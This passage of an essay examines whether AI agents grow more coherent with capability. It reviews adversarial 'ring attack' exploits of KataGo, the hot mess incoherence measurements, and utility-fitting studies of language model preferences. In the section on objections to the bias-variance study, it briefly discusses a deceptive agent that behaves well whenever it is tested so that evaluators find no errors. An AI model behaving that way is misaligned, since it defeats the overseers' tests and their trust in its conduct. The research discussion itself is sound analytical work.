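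KataGo itself has since adopted transformers, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. The new networks are stronger, but it is unclear whether they resist the ring attack.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may never meet a strategy that exploits their shared mistakes. It might be better to train against a varied population of opponents, or to aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit, as researchers did for limit hold'em. Nobody has shown that either approach would protect a Go program.

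### How much people can predict

Yudkowsky's claim about what people can predict is strongest for conflicts hidden in large sets of judgments, where finding them is too hard for anyone. In the factoring bet, people can predict that the agent will misjudge a digit, but this is better described as ignorance, and a cautious agent need not lose much from it.

KataGo is a more serious problem for the claim. People knew about the ring attack and could explain it to beginners. About 17 months after KataGo's developers began training it against the attack, people could still predict that it would misjudge new versions. Yudkowsky could reply that KataGo can't examine its own reasoning and so has not gone through the kind of optimization he has in mind. This is a fair reply, but it means the claim applies only to agents that are good at finding their own blind spots as well as performing very strongly.

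Before 2022, the claim would have seemed true of KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for three years, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these weaknesses. The best prediction for any particular move was that it would be good. People found the weaknesses by training an adversary against a copy of the program, and they didn't have to become better at Go than KataGo to do it. How well people can predict a more advanced agent's mistakes may likewise depend on whether they can run copies of it and have enough compute for the search.

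## What measurements of AI systems show about consistency as capability grows

KataGo is a single program that plays a single game, but researchers have also measured whether language models become more consistent as they become more capable. The results of two prominent studies seem to conflict. One found that larger models' stated preferences fit a utility function better. The other found that models working on long tasks tend to fail differently on each attempt, and that larger models' failures are not reliably more consistent.

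### The hot mess hypothesis

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He reasoned that acting only to maximize a utility function is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

He tested the idea with a survey. One group of people ranked AI models, well-known humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The entities that the first group considered more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second.

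The survey measured impressions, and respondents may have understood coherence differently. In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of later work on the hypothesis, a commenter points out that respondents rated a thermostat as more coherent than Google. A thermostat has one simple goal, while a company can pursue many goals skillfully. Having many goals is compatible with coherence in the sense of the expected-utility theorems, because a utility function can have any number of terms. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment.

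### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They asked a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around their own average. The model's incoherence on a set of questions is the share of the error that comes from variance:

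incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 11, 11, 13 and 13. Its average answer is 12, so its bias² is 4. Its variance is 1, so its error is 5 and its incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is 0.2. A better model answers 10, 10, 10 and 11. Its bias² is 0.0625 and its variance is 0.1875, so its error is 0.25 and its incoherence is 0.75. Incoherence measures how a model's error divides between bias and variance, regardless of the error's size.

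For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure defines error as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. If a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one a probability of 90% on one attempt and 10% on the next, its average error is 1.20, made up of 0.69 bias and 0.51 variance. Two other versions of the measure gave similar results.

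Hägele and colleagues used five kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require scientific reasoning;
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, in which a model fixes faults in real software and unit tests check its code;
- safety questions, such as how the model would react to being disconnected;
- a synthetic task, in which small models learn to imitate an optimization program.

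They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, and trained their own models for the synthetic task. They collected at least 30 answers per question unless they note otherwise.

### Longer tasks and larger models

On every task, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain part of this, since models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were much more incoherent than shorter ones, but about equally accurate.

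The effect of model size was less clear. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and their errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though these results were very noisy. Bias fell faster than variance on those questions, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

The pattern was clearer in the synthetic task, where models imitated a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each model learned to predict the next step from the current position, then followed its own predictions. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias again fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

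Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, a single attempt has an incoherence (variance as a share of total error) of 0.8. Averaging 16 independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.25 and the incoherence to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues saw variance fall this way when they combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Larger reasoning budgets also reduced incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. But an agent that acts in the world often can't repeat an action and average the results.

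The measure can also rise because a model has improved. If a model passes a unit test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is p. Incoherence is therefore 0.6 for a model that passes each test 60% of the time, and 0.9 for one that passes each test 90% of the time. This effect probably doesn't explain the results for longer reasoning, because accuracy was lower on the questions that took longer, and about the same for long and short attempts at the same question. But it makes comparisons between models of different ability harder to interpret.

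### Objections to the bias–variance study

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more to the paper's conclusions about model size and risk than to its finding about longer tasks. It argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For example, with Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

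The post also objects to defining incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is more than 99.9% incoherent, though it makes almost no errors. A system far better than people at achieving its goals could therefore count as more incoherent than they are. In the synthetic task, small models missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias is weak evidence about systems that pursue the wrong goal.

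In the same discussion, members of the research team accept that the word "coherence" caused confusion and suggest "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent, and the finding about long tasks as their most robust.

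The team still defends the basic idea that if a powerful model's rare errors are scattered, they are less likely to add up to the pursuit of one wrong goal across many copies and over time. It also replies that the measure would show a deceptive agent as biased, since the agent would consistently bring about an outcome that people did not want. But this works only if the agent acts on its goal during the test, because an agent that behaved well whenever people tested it would make no errors to measure.

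Variation between runs also doesn't show that any single run is incoherent. Suppose an agent picks one of two goals at random at the start of each run and then pursues it perfectly. Its results would vary widely from run to run, but an observer who watched only one run would see a consistent maximizer.

### Fitting utility functions to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences instead of errors. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open-weight models of many sizes, as follows:

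1. The model reads two outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". It must say which it prefers by answering only "A" or "B".
2. The researchers repeat the question, usually ten times, and also swap the order of the outcomes. The share of answers for each outcome gives a probability that the model prefers it.
3. They fit a utility to each outcome. The utility varies at random around a mean μ with variance σ², and the model should prefer x to y with probability Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, this probability is 84%.
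4. They check how well the fitted utilities predict choices that they left out of the fit.

As models became larger, the predictions became more accurate and preference cycles became rarer. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

Larger models also followed expected utility more closely when one option was a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In another test, the models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

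### Whether the wording creates the preferences

Some of the fitted utilities looked alarming, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether such preferences depended on superficial features of the prompts, and found that the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages, different option labels, and changes in punctuation and phrasing.

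Larger changes to the question do affect the results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries using a five-point scale with a neutral middle option, and the scores came out nearly equal. Without the neutral option, a ranking of countries appeared. Mazeika and colleagues offer a partial answer. They found that models often express indifference by always choosing the same letter, which averages out to 50% when the researchers swap the order of the options. This explains how the method handles ties, but not why a ranking disappears when a neutral option is available. The preferences may be real but so slight that they appear only when the model has to choose.

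The original prompts also do not say that saving one group means letting the other die, so a model might be judging which piece of news is better rather than whom to save. Different answers to these two questions would not by themselves be incoherent, but they would mean that people can't use the fitted utilities to predict what the model would do in a real emergency.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that models' preferences stay coherent when the form of a prompt changes, but argues that the deployment setting reshapes them. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, report that nine open-weight models gave stable preferences about flights, restaurants and products when the wording and order changed. The choice of model made more difference than the wording of the prompt.

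### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have replicated the bias–variance study on the leading models of late 2026, which are several generations newer than the ones it tested. The evidence on preferences is more recent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fit, so the basic result holds for newer models.

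A good fit to one set of choices doesn't guarantee consistent choices when the options change slightly. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 outcomes, each in seven versions from worst to best. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

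| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest was less consistent than the mid-sized one. The test is strict, since even one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Three models from one family are also too few to establish a trend with size.

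Asking for the same preference in two ways can also expose a conflict. Suppose hotel A costs $200 and hotel B costs $300. When asked about each hotel separately, a model estimates that a certain traveler would pay up to $260 for A and $340 for B. This makes A the better deal, since it is worth $60 more than its price to the traveler, while B is worth only $40 more. When asked to compare the two offers directly, the model estimates that the traveler would prefer B unless its price rose by at least $15, which makes B the better deal.

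Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, looked for conflicts like this in six models. The number of clear reversals in 48 comparisons ranged from one (2%) for GPT-5.5 to six (12.5%) for Claude Opus 4.8. Even the best-fitting dollar values for the hotels left typical errors of 19% to 20% of the price for the three proprietary models and 23% to 45% for the three open-weight ones. For flights and apartments, the errors were 1.6% to 6.1%. The models were judging what a described person would want, not reporting their own preferences, and the researchers did not test people for comparison.

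Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A single ranking plus independent noise did not fit the whole pattern of its answers, so random scatter may not explain such conflicts.

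A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better. This resembles Bales's company board, whose members each have consistent preferences but produce a cycle when they vote. For these moral choices, the best mixture was equivalent to about one ranking for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But it was equivalent to about three when Gemma 4 31B judged jokes, so a model can be consistent in one area and not in another.

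Consistent preferences may also have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the text written for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to make an effort, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. So the models could write better, but the prospect of a preferred outcome did not lead them to. They may not have believed the promise, but the result still shows that fitted utilities can predict a model's answers without predicting how hard it works.

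### How both results can hold

Hägele and colleagues measure how errors scatter around a right answer, while Mazeika and colleagues measure whether choices with no right answer are consistent with one another. A model can improve on the second measure without improving on the first, partly because the second fits utilities to the choices by averaging repeated answers and treating their scatter as random variation in utility.

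Consistency also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a model chooses the option with the higher fitted utility 99% of the time. Its preferences look almost perfectly consistent in a test with single choices, but in a project with 100 such choices, it follows them throughout only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the time. In the other runs, it usually departs from them at different points, so the results may vary widely.

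Neither study tests whether a model maximizes expected utility over a long plan. Mazeika and colleagues use lotteries that involve a single choice, and they use two-step processes with only four states to test whether models value things as means to an end. SWE-bench requires many actions, but its unit tests measure whether the code works, not whether the model's decisions along the way fit a utility function.

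### What the views of hardness predict

The hardness theorems do not predict any of these curves by themselves, but each view of what they mean suggests a pattern:

| View | Conflicts that are easy to find | Hard problems with connected decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly optimized agents will look coherent | Disappear as capability grows | Conflicts remain, but people can't predict them |
| Hardness undermines the prediction | May disappear | Conflicts remain even as results improve, and removing them makes results worse |
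| Limited computation changes the form of coherence | Disappear once the agent can afford to check for them | Conflicts begin at a problem size that grows with the agent's computing budget |

The existing results fit parts of all three views. Large models show almost no cycles, as all three views predict for simple choices. The failures that Ajayi and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's prediction, since anyone can check whether a model prefers a better version of the same outcome. But reasoning helped in the same experiment, which suggests that limited computation was part of the cause.

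Scattered errors on hard tasks are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim than they may seem. Bias is the part of an error that an observer could predict after watching many attempts. If most of the error is variance, the observer may know that the model will often fail but not in which direction, which fits his claim. These experiments don't test Camara's theorems, because none of them requires a model to make many decisions whose values depend on one another.

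A more decisive experiment would give models a stated objective and menus of connected decisions, such as Camara's investments. The researchers would build each menu around a very good combination, so they would know one even when no available program could find it. After a model chose, they would offer it a direct choice between its own combination and the better one. If it switched, it would be reversing its earlier choice, like the shopper with two bags. Repeating each menu at least 30 times would separate stable conflicts from random variation, and menus of the same length with unconnected decisions would show how much of the effect came from length alone.

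The researchers could then vary the reasoning budget and the number of decisions. If limited computation is the main cause of reversals, they should begin at larger menus when the budget is larger. The researchers could also train a copy of the model to avoid reversals. Ajayi and colleagues already propose using their test as a training signal. The researchers could then compare the copy with the original on new menus. If coherence comes from removing waste, the copy should do at least as well as the original. If Camara's trilemma describes ordinary tasks as well as the worst case, the copy should become more consistent but do worse.
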